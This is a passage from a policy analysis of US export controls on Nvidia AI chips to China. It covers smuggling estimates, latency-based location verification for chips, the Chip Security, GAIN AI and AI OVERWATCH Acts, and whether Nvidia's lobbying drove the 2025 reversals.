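per chip, including the servers. At that price, $1 billion buys about 29,000 chips, so a full year at the same rate would come to about 115,000. The actual number would be lower if smugglers charged more than the normal price. Even so, the result is fairly close to Grunewald and Fist's median, though the two figures cover different years and both rely partly on press reports.

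Criminal cases give a rough minimum for the scale of chip smuggling. The Justice Department reports that prosecutors under the second Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. Two billion dollars would buy about 57,000 chips at Megaspeed's average price, but these are allegations and may cover several years.

Megaspeed's 136,000 processors don't belong in any of these totals because they are purchases, and no agency has published a count of how many, if any, went to China. But they show how much one customer could matter, since they nearly equal Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of all chips smuggled in 2024.

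### How a chip can prove where it is

BIS could learn more if chips could prove their location. GPS isn't much use for this, because data centers block the signals and it is possible to fake them. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposed measuring how quickly a chip answers a message instead. It works in four steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge.
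2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The server checks the signature against a matching public key, which confirms that this particular chip answered. Because the number is random, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
4. The server measures how long the answer took and calculates the farthest away the chip could be.

The calculation relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go to the chip and back, so

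distance ≤ 300 km × response time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away, since no signal travels faster than light. The chip can't be in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is more than 1,900 kilometers from Singapore. A round trip to Hainan would take at least 12.7 milliseconds, and closer to 19 in practice, because light travels about a third slower in optical fiber.

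A dishonest owner can delay a chip's response but can't speed it up, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but never closer. The method is therefore good at confirming that a chip is where it should be, but much worse at proving that it has moved. A congested network could slow a response, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected wouldn't respond at all. Officials would have to treat slow or missing responses as reasons to inspect a site. A missing response from one chip means little, but missing responses from 5,000 chips sold to the same buyer would justify a visit.

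The method also has trouble near China's borders. A server in Hanoi, roughly 150 kilometers from China, would need an answer within a millisecond to rule out a chip across the border, and producing the signature could take longer than that. The chip also has to keep its key secret, since anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Location verification can't reveal who is using a chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia.

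Still, in the Megaspeed case it would have let Nvidia check whether the chips Megaspeed didn't want it to see had left Southeast Asia, without waiting for permission to enter the building.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on exported advanced AI chips. Companies could use hardware, software or firmware (the low-level code that runs a device), so the bill wouldn't require a new chip design. License holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering.

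The bill's second duty, which would require a license holder to report any diversion it learns of, may matter as much as the first. Under the current rules, a company can stop selling to a suspicious customer without disclosing why.

The bill would also have the Commerce and Defense Departments study further security features, including ways to check what a chip is used for and to change how an illegally obtained chip works. Commerce could later require any it considered appropriate.

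### Nvidia's software and its objections

Nvidia has already built a form of location verification. In December 2025, it announced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets data center operators monitor the temperature, power use and location of their chips. Reuters reported that the location feature relies partly on how long chips take to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Huang told the Senate committee that Nvidia had deployed the software "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".

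Nvidia nevertheless opposes building controls into its chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hackers and hostile governments would eventually find any back door (a hidden way into a device) or kill switch (a way to disable it remotely) and use it against the chip's owner. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s while keeping a way to decode its messages. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and it failed. Reber accepted features like those that locate a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

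These are strong arguments against a kill switch, because hospitals, banks and research laboratories run on Nvidia's chips, and an attacker who learned to switch them off could do enormous damage. The arguments are much weaker against location verification, because a chip that signs a random number doesn't reveal its owner's data or accept any commands. The method doesn't have to be secret, so outside experts could look for flaws. Nvidia's recent data center chips already contain secret keys, which customers use to confirm that a chip is genuine before trusting it with sensitive data.

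Nvidia can reply that if the government can require one feature, it can require others, and the bill's study of ways to alter illegally obtained chips makes this a reasonable concern. Congress could address it by requiring location verification and explicitly ruling out remote shutdown.

The commercial objection is harder to answer. Foreign customers may distrust any chip that reports to an American company or agency, however little it reports. Chinese buyers reacted that way when Beijing raised questions about the H20, and customers in other countries might also turn to Chinese chips. Better enforcement could be worth losing some of these customers. The number lost would depend partly on who ran the checks.

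Nvidia's preferred solution avoids this drawback because installing the software was optional for customers when Nvidia announced it. An honest data center operator might well install it, since it also helps to spot overheating chips, but a smuggler has good reason not to.

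## Why did Congress drop chip limits in 2025 and return to them in 2026?

In 2025, Congress dropped a chip limit from the defense policy bill (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 when Nvidia and the White House opposed it. By November 30, 2026, Congress was close to imposing location checks and other chip limits in the fiscal 2027 bill. That day, Nvidia announced that some customers would have to use its tracking software after all. The requirement covers "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

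Supporters of chip limits try to attach them to the defense bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The House and Senate write separate versions, and then leaders and committee chairs negotiate a final text. They can drop a provision at that stage without either chamber voting on it. The White House also usually presses for last changes during these negotiations, according to *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية.

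### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have made Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers offer their powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote the proposal and got it into the Senate's defense bill. The Senate passed that bill 77 to 20 in October 2025, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). The vote was on the whole bill, so we don't know how many senators would have supported the chip provision alone.

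The Act would have worked like a ban on sales to China when chips were scarce and done little at other times. Suppose Nvidia can supply 100,000 chips in a quarter, American customers want 120,000, and Chinese customers want 30,000 and will pay more. Without the Act, Nvidia could sell 30,000 to China if it had the licenses, leaving 70,000 for American customers. With the Act, American customers could buy all 100,000 and China would get none. If American demand fell to 80,000, Nvidia could sell the other 20,000 to China.

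Nvidia maintained that it never left American customers short to supply foreign ones, and that the bill would therefore solve a problem that didn't exist. If so, Nvidia should have lost few sales under the bill. But it would also have had to show for each export that American buyers had already had their chance, which could have been hard with a long waiting list. Nvidia and administration officials also made their usual argument that it was better for Chinese companies to rely on American technology than on Huawei's, as Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) reported.

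### Why did the hyperscalers break with Nvidia?

Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that officials in Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. Both companies are among Nvidia's largest customers and had commercial reasons to want the law. It would have given them priority over Chinese buyers for chips that were in short supply, and with fewer bidders they might have paid less. It would also have slowed the expansion of Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba, which compete with Microsoft and Amazon in other countries. Amazon may have kept its support quiet because Nvidia decides how to divide scarce chips among its customers.

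Nvidia got its way on this bill even though it faced companies with a lot to gain and plenty of money for lobbying, as well as the scattered public of Olson's theory. The hyperscalers' support isn't good evidence that the Act would have made the country safer, though, because they wanted to be first in line for chips and were no more disinterested than Nvidia.

### How the GAIN AI Act disappeared

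On December 3, 2025, the day Huang met Trump and Republican senators, Bloomberg Law reported that lawmakers had left the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill. Negotiators agreed on the final text that weekend. They kept two other measures aimed at China, as Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Biotech, Investments Are on Track to Face New US Curbs* (2025) noted. One restricted government-funded contracts with some Chinese biotechnology companies, and the other let the administration bar American investment in Chinese AI.

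Congress was therefore willing to restrict business with China in the same bill. But the investment measure gave the president a power he could choose whether to use, while the GAIN AI Act would have limited what he could approve. Negotiators may have dropped the act mainly to avoid a fight with the White House. Because Nvidia and the president both opposed it, it's hard to say how much Nvidia's lobbying affected the outcome.

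At the Senate hearing in December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had "spent $5 million dollars" and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his bill. Nvidia reported spending about that much on all its federal lobbying in 2025, so it probably spent less fighting this one bill. Huang had just told the senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies first. When Banks reminded him that he had once called the bill harmful to the United States, Huang said he didn't recall saying so and didn't know the bill's details.

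Nvidia's victory was also incomplete. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) notes that the administration put the GAIN AI Act's core principles into the January 2026 rule on the H200, which requires exporters to certify that a sale to China won't delay American orders. BIS can remove that condition whenever it likes, which it couldn't do if the condition were in a statute.

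### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Members of Congress began proposing chip limits again almost immediately. On December 4, 2025, senators from both parties proposed halting licenses for chips more powerful than those already approved for China. Four days later, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200. On December 19, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. His draft would require the administration to notify Congress before any sale to an adversary of a chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

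Mast modeled the procedure on the one for foreign arms sales. His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, less than a week after the H200 rule took effect. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reported that the committee's version also banned sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least two years.

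Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced a Senate version in April. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would require BIS to refuse every license to sell a "restricted" chip to a company based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or to its foreign subsidiaries. A chip is restricted if its total processing performance (TPP) is 21,000 or more. That includes Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 36,000, but not the H200, which has a TPP of 15,832.

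A lower limit of 4,800 applies to data center chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026. Without it, Nvidia could cut a B200 in half, to a TPP of about 18,000, and sell it in China. The lower limit for new chips therefore blocks the strategy that produced the A800, the H800 and the H20.

Less powerful chips would need individual licenses, and the bill defines them broadly. Any data center chip with at least 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth would need a license, including the H20, which has 4,000. BIS couldn't change the bill's thresholds for at least two years, and then only if a majority of the departments on its Operating Committee agreed.

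Before approving a license for one of these chips, BIS would have to give two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice, with the number of chips, the buyer's name and the conditions of sale. It would also have to certify, among other things, that:

- the sale has enforceable safeguards to ensure the buyer doesn't support its country's military, intelligence or surveillance services
- American customers will still be able to get the chips
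- the United States will keep its lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power

The bill as introduced would also cancel existing licenses for China and bar BIS from issuing new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department gave Congress a strategy for winning the "artificial intelligence race". In that strategy, the department would have to determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones. Nvidia's case for selling to China depends heavily on the claim that it would. Officials have argued about this but have not yet had to publish an answer.

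Another part of the bill could benefit hyperscalers by letting the government designate an American company as a "trusted United States person". That company could then ship chips to its own data centers abroad without a license, except in Hong Kong, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. Companies such as Microsoft currently need licenses to send chips to many countries, so the change would spare them delay and uncertainty. Nvidia might also gain, since it sells them the chips.

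### A shorter ban

In July 2026, Banks got the Act into the Senate's defense bill with an 18-month ban. The ban's length had changed several times since December, when Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025) described the earlier Senate proposal.

| Date | Proposal | Length of ban on the most powerful chips |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Secure and Feasible Exports Act | At least 30 months |
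| January 2026 | AI OVERWATCH Act, House committee version | At least two years |
| April 2026 | AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced in the Senate | No end date in the ban itself |
| July 2026 | Senate defense bill | 18 months |
| December 2026 | Final defense package, as reported | At least 18 months |

Banks presented the July version as support for Trump's policy, because the administration was already refusing to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China. A ban on them would not reduce Nvidia's current sales, but it would remove the company's chance to change the president's mind. That chance is worth a lot to Nvidia, because Trump allowed H20 sales again within three months of restricting them.

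Banks's office also listed somewhat different certifications for less advanced chips. Commerce would have to confirm that exports wouldn't divert manufacturing capacity at foundries or let unauthorized users reach the chips remotely.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would amend the 2018 export control law so that BIS could require a license when a foreign customer uses a controlled chip remotely, even if the chip never moves.

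Because no law gave BIS explicit authority over remote use of chips, it had to base its November 2026 rule on its authority over shipments of chips to data centers. Such a law would make it harder for exporters to dispute BIS's power to regulate rentals.

Remote access divides the companies differently. A hyperscaler that likes getting chips before other buyers may still want Chinese customers for its data centers in Singapore or Malaysia, and it would need the licenses. The final defense package reportedly covers remote access as part of the AI OVERWATCH Act, in language that Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican from Pennsylvania, supports.

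### The campaign of autumn 2026

By mid-July, senators had added the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which restricts chipmaking equipment, to the defense bill. Beijing objected at once (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its own defense bill the same month, 216 to 212, mostly along party lines (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The close vote gave Republican leaders reason to look for Democratic support for the final version, and Warren and other Democrats wanted the chip measures.

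Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the chip limits, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Warren responded by pressing Trump to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table. When Trump met Xi Jinping that month, Senate Democrats pressed him on export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Opponents outside the industry included Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, who argued as late as November 17 in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that lawmakers should pass the defense bill without the limits because they would harm the AI chip industry.

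By then the scandal over Huang's relationship with Alice Huang and Nvidia's sales to her former company, Megaspeed, had made that case much harder to win. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) had predicted on November 10 that the allegations would help the three measures. Many Republicans soon joined Democrats in calling for tighter controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026).

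On November 19, Mast's committee published records of the licenses the administration had granted for China. Commerce had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent could receive 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Both companies and two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD, are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some buyers were added only after getting their licenses.

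These approvals were close to the most that the January rule would allow. Lawfare calculates that the rule's cap, half of American sales, would let China have nearly 900,000 chips as powerful as the H200, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. Far fewer seem to have reached Chinese companies, so Beijing was apparently limiting the chips more effectively than Washington's licensing process, which weakens the case for leaving the decisions to Commerce.

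### Has the 2026 law passed?

Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills to the final defense package on December 3, 2026, shortly before he opened the televised hearing with Huang. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as reporting that this was the first time he had signaled support for them. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so the negotiators needed only Scott's approval.

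The package would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It would also require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. These terms come from people familiar with the negotiations, who described them before the text was public and said the bills had changed only slightly. Details such as whether the package would cancel existing H200 licenses could matter a great deal to Nvidia.

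Congress had not passed the package by December 7. That day IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks was urging the Senate to act without delay. Scott told Fox News the same day that he was confident the measures could pass in December, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026).

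Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips from China, الاقتصادية reports. That position is consistent with the ban, but he may not support the 30-day review, which would limit his freedom to approve H200 sales. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign the bill anyway because it also contains military spending he wants. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

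### What changed between the two years?

The same Republican majorities handled both defense bills. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, but the winners don't take their seats until January 2027. The election could still have affected the 2026 bill. Republicans who expected a stricter bill from the next Congress had a reason to settle for this one, and those who had just lost their seats may have been less willing to defend an unpopular company.

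Nvidia's lobbying budget doesn't explain the difference either, since the company spent at about the same rate in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2025.

Public attention clearly changed. In 2025 negotiators could drop the GAIN AI Act in private, and few people outside Washington and the chip industry would notice. In 2026 Scott would have had to reject the chip measures on the day he questioned Huang on national television. This fits Culpepper's argument that business does best when voters aren't watching. It is less clear that voters' opinions changed. In a survey that the Ronald Reagan Institute published on December 3, 57% of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. Banks put support at "over 60 per cent", but that figure is closer to the result for a broader question about priorities in chip trade. One survey can't show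 whether the public felt differently a year earlier.

Congress was also considering a different bill. In 2025 it considered limiting sales that Trump was about to allow. The ban in the 2026 package covers chips he has already refused to sell, so he can sign it without reversing himself. The administration was also less united in 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department over Megaspeed.

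The timing suggests the scandal mattered most. Before the final negotiations, the AI OVERWATCH Act had got about as far in the Senate as the GAIN AI Act had the year before. Nvidia and AMD were still trying to remove it in September, presumably because they thought they could still win. The scandal broke in November, at the stage where the earlier bill had failed, and this time the chip limits survived.

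But the scandal, the election and the open split in the administration came within a few weeks of each other, after Banks had made the bill easier for Trump to accept. Two cases are too few to show whether the limits would have survived without any one of these. A bill this mild might have got through in a quiet year, or a scandal might have saved even the GAIN AI Act. The comparison does show that Nvidia can lose the support of congressional leaders even when it has an ally in the White House.

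If the ban becomes law in December 2026 and lasts exactly 18 months, it will expire in June 2028. Trump will still be president then, and Nvidia will be free to ask him for Blackwell licenses.

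## Did lobbying cause the reversals?

Trump has twice allowed Nvidia to sell chips in China that the government had been blocking, the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 that December. Jensen Huang met him a few days before each decision. The timing makes lobbying the obvious explanation but doesn't prove much, as an earlier episode shows. Feng and Allyn reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025) that the administration had backed off a plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a $1-million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club in April 2025. Within a week of their article, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted the chip after all.

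By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the later decisions count as capture only if they moved policy away from the public interest and Nvidia's actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of that move. Nvidia clearly wanted looser rules and pushed for them. It is harder to show that Nvidia caused them, because officials may have been bargaining with China, raising revenue, protecting their own investments, or acting on a sincere belief that chip sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

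### Persuasion, trade and belief

The AI Diffusion Rule is a poor example of successful lobbying. Nvidia publicly attacked it before BIS abandoned it in May 2025, but Trump would probably have dropped it anyway. It was one of his predecessor's last major rules, and several foreign governments also disliked it. BIS announced the decision while Trump was visiting the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted many more chips.

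Nvidia's influence is easier to see in the H20 decision. The New York Times reported that Huang made his case to Trump in the Oval Office in July 2025, with the White House adviser David Sacks there to support him. By the end of the nearly hour-long meeting, Trump had said that Nvidia's chips could return to China. Huang had spent the previous months traveling with Trump and courting allies in the White House, according to the opening of the Times article in OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*. Huang said "I don't think I changed his mind", as quoted in Windows Central's *I don't think I changed his mind* (2025), but he had good reason to understate his influence, since presidents rarely like to be described as swayed by a chief executive.

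The Japan Times quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick giving a different explanation: "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." China did have leverage, because it had delayed export licenses for rare earths that spring and shortages had forced some American manufacturers to begin shutting down, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. But after the United States allowed exports of the H20, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Governments don't usually turn down something they have just bargained for. Perhaps Chinese negotiators wanted a precedent more than the chip, or perhaps Lutnick was presenting a decision made for other reasons as part of a trade deal.

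The suspension of the affiliates rule in November 2025 was a much clearer trade, in return for Beijing suspending its own measures, according to Caixin Global (2025). Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the administration also shelved several technology restrictions before a planned Trump visit to China, including limits on Chinese hardware in American data centers. Nvidia had no obvious stake in those limits, so trade talks can evidently loosen American controls without its help.

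There is less evidence that Beijing has bargained for Nvidia's chips. Chip controls were "notably absent" from the Trump-Xi summit in May 2026, partly because China felt less urgency about getting relief from them, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). The administration has also tightened chip controls at an awkward time for diplomacy. BIS released the remote access rule two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen to meet Xi in November 2026, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

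Lutnick gave a second reason for the H20 reversal. According to Newsio, he wanted to sell China enough chips that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. Days earlier, Huang had said on a podcast that the American "tech stack" should be the global standard, like the dollar. The similarity makes it hard to separate officials' own beliefs from Nvidia's persuasion. Lutnick and Sacks may already have agreed with Huang. If he convinced them, his lobbying worked, even if their belief is sincere.

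Officials apparently spent longer on the H200. They considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to flooding China with them to overwhelm Huawei, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Trump decided to allow H200 exports after concluding that Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. He did not allow exports of the more powerful Blackwell chips, so Nvidia got only part of what it could have hoped for.

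But the comparison with Huawei was a weak reason. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* puts Huawei's best chips at 60–70% of the H200's capability, and estimates that Huawei can make hundreds of thousands of chips while Nvidia makes millions. Huawei can match an Nvidia system by wiring together more of its own chips, but each system then takes more of a scarce supply. Having a comparable system therefore doesn't mean China could have had comparable computing power overall. It would help to know who gave Trump this comparison, and whether it came from Nvidia.

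### Who stood to make money?

Trump promised that H200 sales would benefit taxpayers, but the revenue is too small to be a convincing motive. In Nvidia's best quarter for licensed sales to China, the 25% tariff would have raised about

0.25 × $2.4 billion = $600 million

which is about 0.05% of federal revenue in an average quarter. Suppose instead that Chinese companies had bought all 879,868 chips that Commerce approved, at about $24,000 each. The tariff would have raised $5.3 billion, or about 0.1% of a year's federal revenue. For the H20, the order of events also counts against this explanation, because the government promised the licenses in July 2025 and Trump confirmed the 15% payment in August. The payments may still have made the sales easier for him to defend.

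Trump also owns Nvidia shares, worth between $13 million and $62 million by August 2026 according to a Washington Post estimate cited in the Dispute Index's *Trump Nvidia stock* (2026). In May 2025, he reported buying as much as $5 million of Nvidia stock days before the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, according to a letter from House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026). He bought more in September 2026, up to $265,000 according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump bought up to US$265,000 of Nvidia stock in September, disclosure shows* (2026), or up to $380,000 according to Mollman's *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX*.

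The White House says that independent institutions manage the president's investments and that neither he nor his family can influence what they buy. Mollman notes that the disclosure doesn't establish that Trump directed any trade or benefited from particular decisions. His likely gain from the China decisions was also modest, which makes it a weak motive for a billionaire, though still a serious conflict of interest for a public official. Nvidia's best quarter in China supplied about 2% of its data center revenue. If sales at that rate raised the share price by 2%, a stake of $13 million to $62 million would gain roughly $260,000 to $1.2 million.

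Lutnick's family firm, Cantor Fitzgerald, held Nvidia shares and has done business with data center companies in Southeast Asia. China Money Network's *China Chip Loophole Puts Howard Lutnick and Cantor Ties under Scrutiny* (2026), which retells New York Times reporting, adds that Cantor held the shares for clients and that the data center companies were a small part of its business. The Times found no evidence that these investments influenced Lutnick. He finished transferring his stake in Cantor to his family by October 2025. Before that, the White House gave him a "limited waiver" of the conflict-of-interest law so that he could take part in certain decisions affecting the firm.

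The Commerce Department says Lutnick followed his ethics agreements and doesn't discuss department business with his sons. Cantor calls the allegations inaccurate, according to The Dispute Index's *Lutnick, Cantor Fitzgerald and Nvidia* (2026).

Cantor's data center ties would explain resistance to the remote access rule better than they would explain the sale of H200s to China. One client, Bitdeer, expects $1.7 billion in revenue over five years from a Malaysian data center that will probably serve Tencent. Data centers like this one do well because Chinese companies can't buy the best chips at home, so direct sales to China would compete with them.

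Lutnick did want a milder remote access rule. China Money Network describes a Commerce proposal that would have covered seven countries and exempted data centers already filled with American chips. Their operators would have had to notify the government about Chinese customers training AI models, but wouldn't automatically have needed a license. BIS's final rule requires licenses and covers existing data centers. Lutnick may have been protecting Cantor's clients, listening to Nvidia, or acting on an honest belief that the stricter version went too far, and any of these would have led him to the same proposal.

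### Do chip sales preserve American leverage?

Whether any of this was capture depends on whether the sales were good for the United States. Carpenter suggested looking for the public interest in statutes, but the 2018 export control law supports both sides. Under it, the government is supposed to restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, and also to keep American companies competitive in global markets.

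Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on its chips, and moving those programs to Huawei's chips takes time and money. Nvidia and Sacks argue that Chinese developers will do that work anyway if they can't get Nvidia's chips, and that Huawei will gain customers, revenue and better software. Huawei could then compete with Nvidia in other countries. China would depend less on the United States, and Washington would have little leverage over it.

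Critics reply that China has plenty of researchers and electricity but can't make enough good chips, because its foundries lack the most advanced equipment. A chip that China buys will keep working for years, whatever Washington later decides. BISI estimates that without any exports of advanced chips, American computing capacity in 2026 would be ten times China's.

The disagreement comes down largely to how many Chinese chips each imported one replaces:

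China's extra compute = imported compute × (1 − d)

Here d is the amount of domestically made compute that China loses, now or later, for each unit it imports. If d is zero, every imported chip adds fully to China's total. If d is above one, the imports eventually leave China with less compute than it would have had without them.

In 2026, d is probably close to zero. Lawfare's comparison implies that Chinese factories were expected to make chips equivalent to about 450,000 H200s this year, while Nvidia and AMD's proposed exports to China came to 3.4 million chips. Exporters may ask for more than they expect to sell, and some of those chips may be weaker than the H200, but a quarter of the proposed exports would still be 850,000 chips. With demand so far above domestic supply, Chinese chipmakers can sell everything they make whether or not Nvidia is in the market.

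Other evidence points to a shortage. Chinese companies pay to use chips in Malaysia, and smugglers find buyers for restricted ones. Domino Theory describes Chinese firms as "desperate for more computing power". Jefferies estimates that the remote access rule could cost Nvidia at least $44 billion in a year, which suggests that Chinese demand for rented chips is very large, though other customers in the affected countries could account for some of that figure.

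Huawei's rising share of the Chinese market is not enough to show that the controls helped it make more chips. Nvidia can point to its own shrinking share. Huang has said that the company had about 95% of the market before the controls, and it had 55% in 2025. But a ban can shrink Nvidia's share without any increase in Chinese output. If Nvidia sells 60 chips and Chinese companies sell 40, and a ban then cuts Nvidia's sales to 30, the Chinese share rises from 40% to 57%.

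The long-term argument is stronger. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. But Rhodium doubts that renewed sales can keep China dependent on American technology, because Beijing wants to be self-reliant. China's response to the H200 has supported this view so far. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that in January 2026, Chinese customs officials told agents that the chips were "not permitted" to enter, and Beijing told companies to halt orders. Sacks himself had conceded a month earlier that China was rejecting the chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

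Beijing's refusal weakens the arguments both for and against selling it chips, because chips it won't let in can't make China dependent on them or strengthen China's AI companies. The refusal also suggests that Chinese leaders consider an independent chip industry worth a few years of scarce compute.

If leverage is the aim, renting chips to Chinese companies makes more sense than selling them. A developer who rents in Malaysia still writes for CUDA, and the data center can cut off access within minutes, whereas an H200 sold to a company in Hangzhou can't be recalled. Yet since November 2026, American rules have been stricter for large rentals than for approved H200 sales, so it is hard to believe that both policies came from a consistent theory of leverage. The critics have the better argument about the effects of direct sales over the next few years, but nobody has good evidence yet about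 the effects over ten.

### When Nvidia lost

Nvidia has also lost important fights. In July 2023, Huang and the heads of Intel and Qualcomm met senior Biden administration officials to argue against further restrictions, and three months later BIS banned the A800 and H800. The H20 restriction in April 2025 cost the company $4.5 billion in write-offs. If Congress enacts the chip limits in the fiscal 2027 defense bill, that will be a third major defeat, and the remote access rule may cost the company more than any of them.

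Nvidia already dominated its market in 2023, so dominance alone can't explain why controls on its chips were loosened later. All three decisions to loosen them came between May 2025 and January 2026, under a president willing to overrule officials worried about security. This fits the finding by Ansolabehere and colleagues that a change of party in a congressional seat mattered far more than contributions. Who holds office may matter more to Nvidia than how much it spends on lobbying.

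These defeats show that Nvidia doesn't simply write the rules, but they are consistent with it having enough influence to tip close decisions, since a company with that much influence would still lose whenever officials were united against it. Nvidia may also have had less reason to fight in October 2023, because it could sell the blocked chips elsewhere and so stood to lose little.

### The companies that want stricter controls

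Nvidia's opponents lobby too. Anthropic outspent Nvidia on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, though neither company lobbied only on chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Tighter controls would also benefit his company, because Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek and Alibaba would have less compute and American developers might find chips easier to get.

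Amodei's concern about security can be sincere even though his company would gain, just as Huang can honestly believe that exports help the United States. Advocacy groups such as the Alliance for Secure AI have less to gain commercially because they don't sell models or chips, but their donors may have interests of their own.

Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering, though he was talking about AI safety laws, not chip controls. In principle, strict chip controls could also result from regulatory capture in Stigler's sense, because a ban that holds back Chinese AI companies protects American ones from competition.

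There is little sign that Anthropic or the hyperscalers caused the original controls. The Biden administration imposed them in 2022, before ChatGPT came out and when Anthropic was a year-old startup, and justified them on military grounds. These companies could more easily have shaped later details. A useful test is whether a provision would still be worth having if no American company profited from it. A ban on sales of the most powerful chips might pass, because its security purpose doesn't depend on who gets the chips instead. The GAIN AI Act does worse, because it would have restrained sales to China only while chips were scarce, even though the security risk of those sales doesn't depend on scarcity.

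### Which records would settle more?

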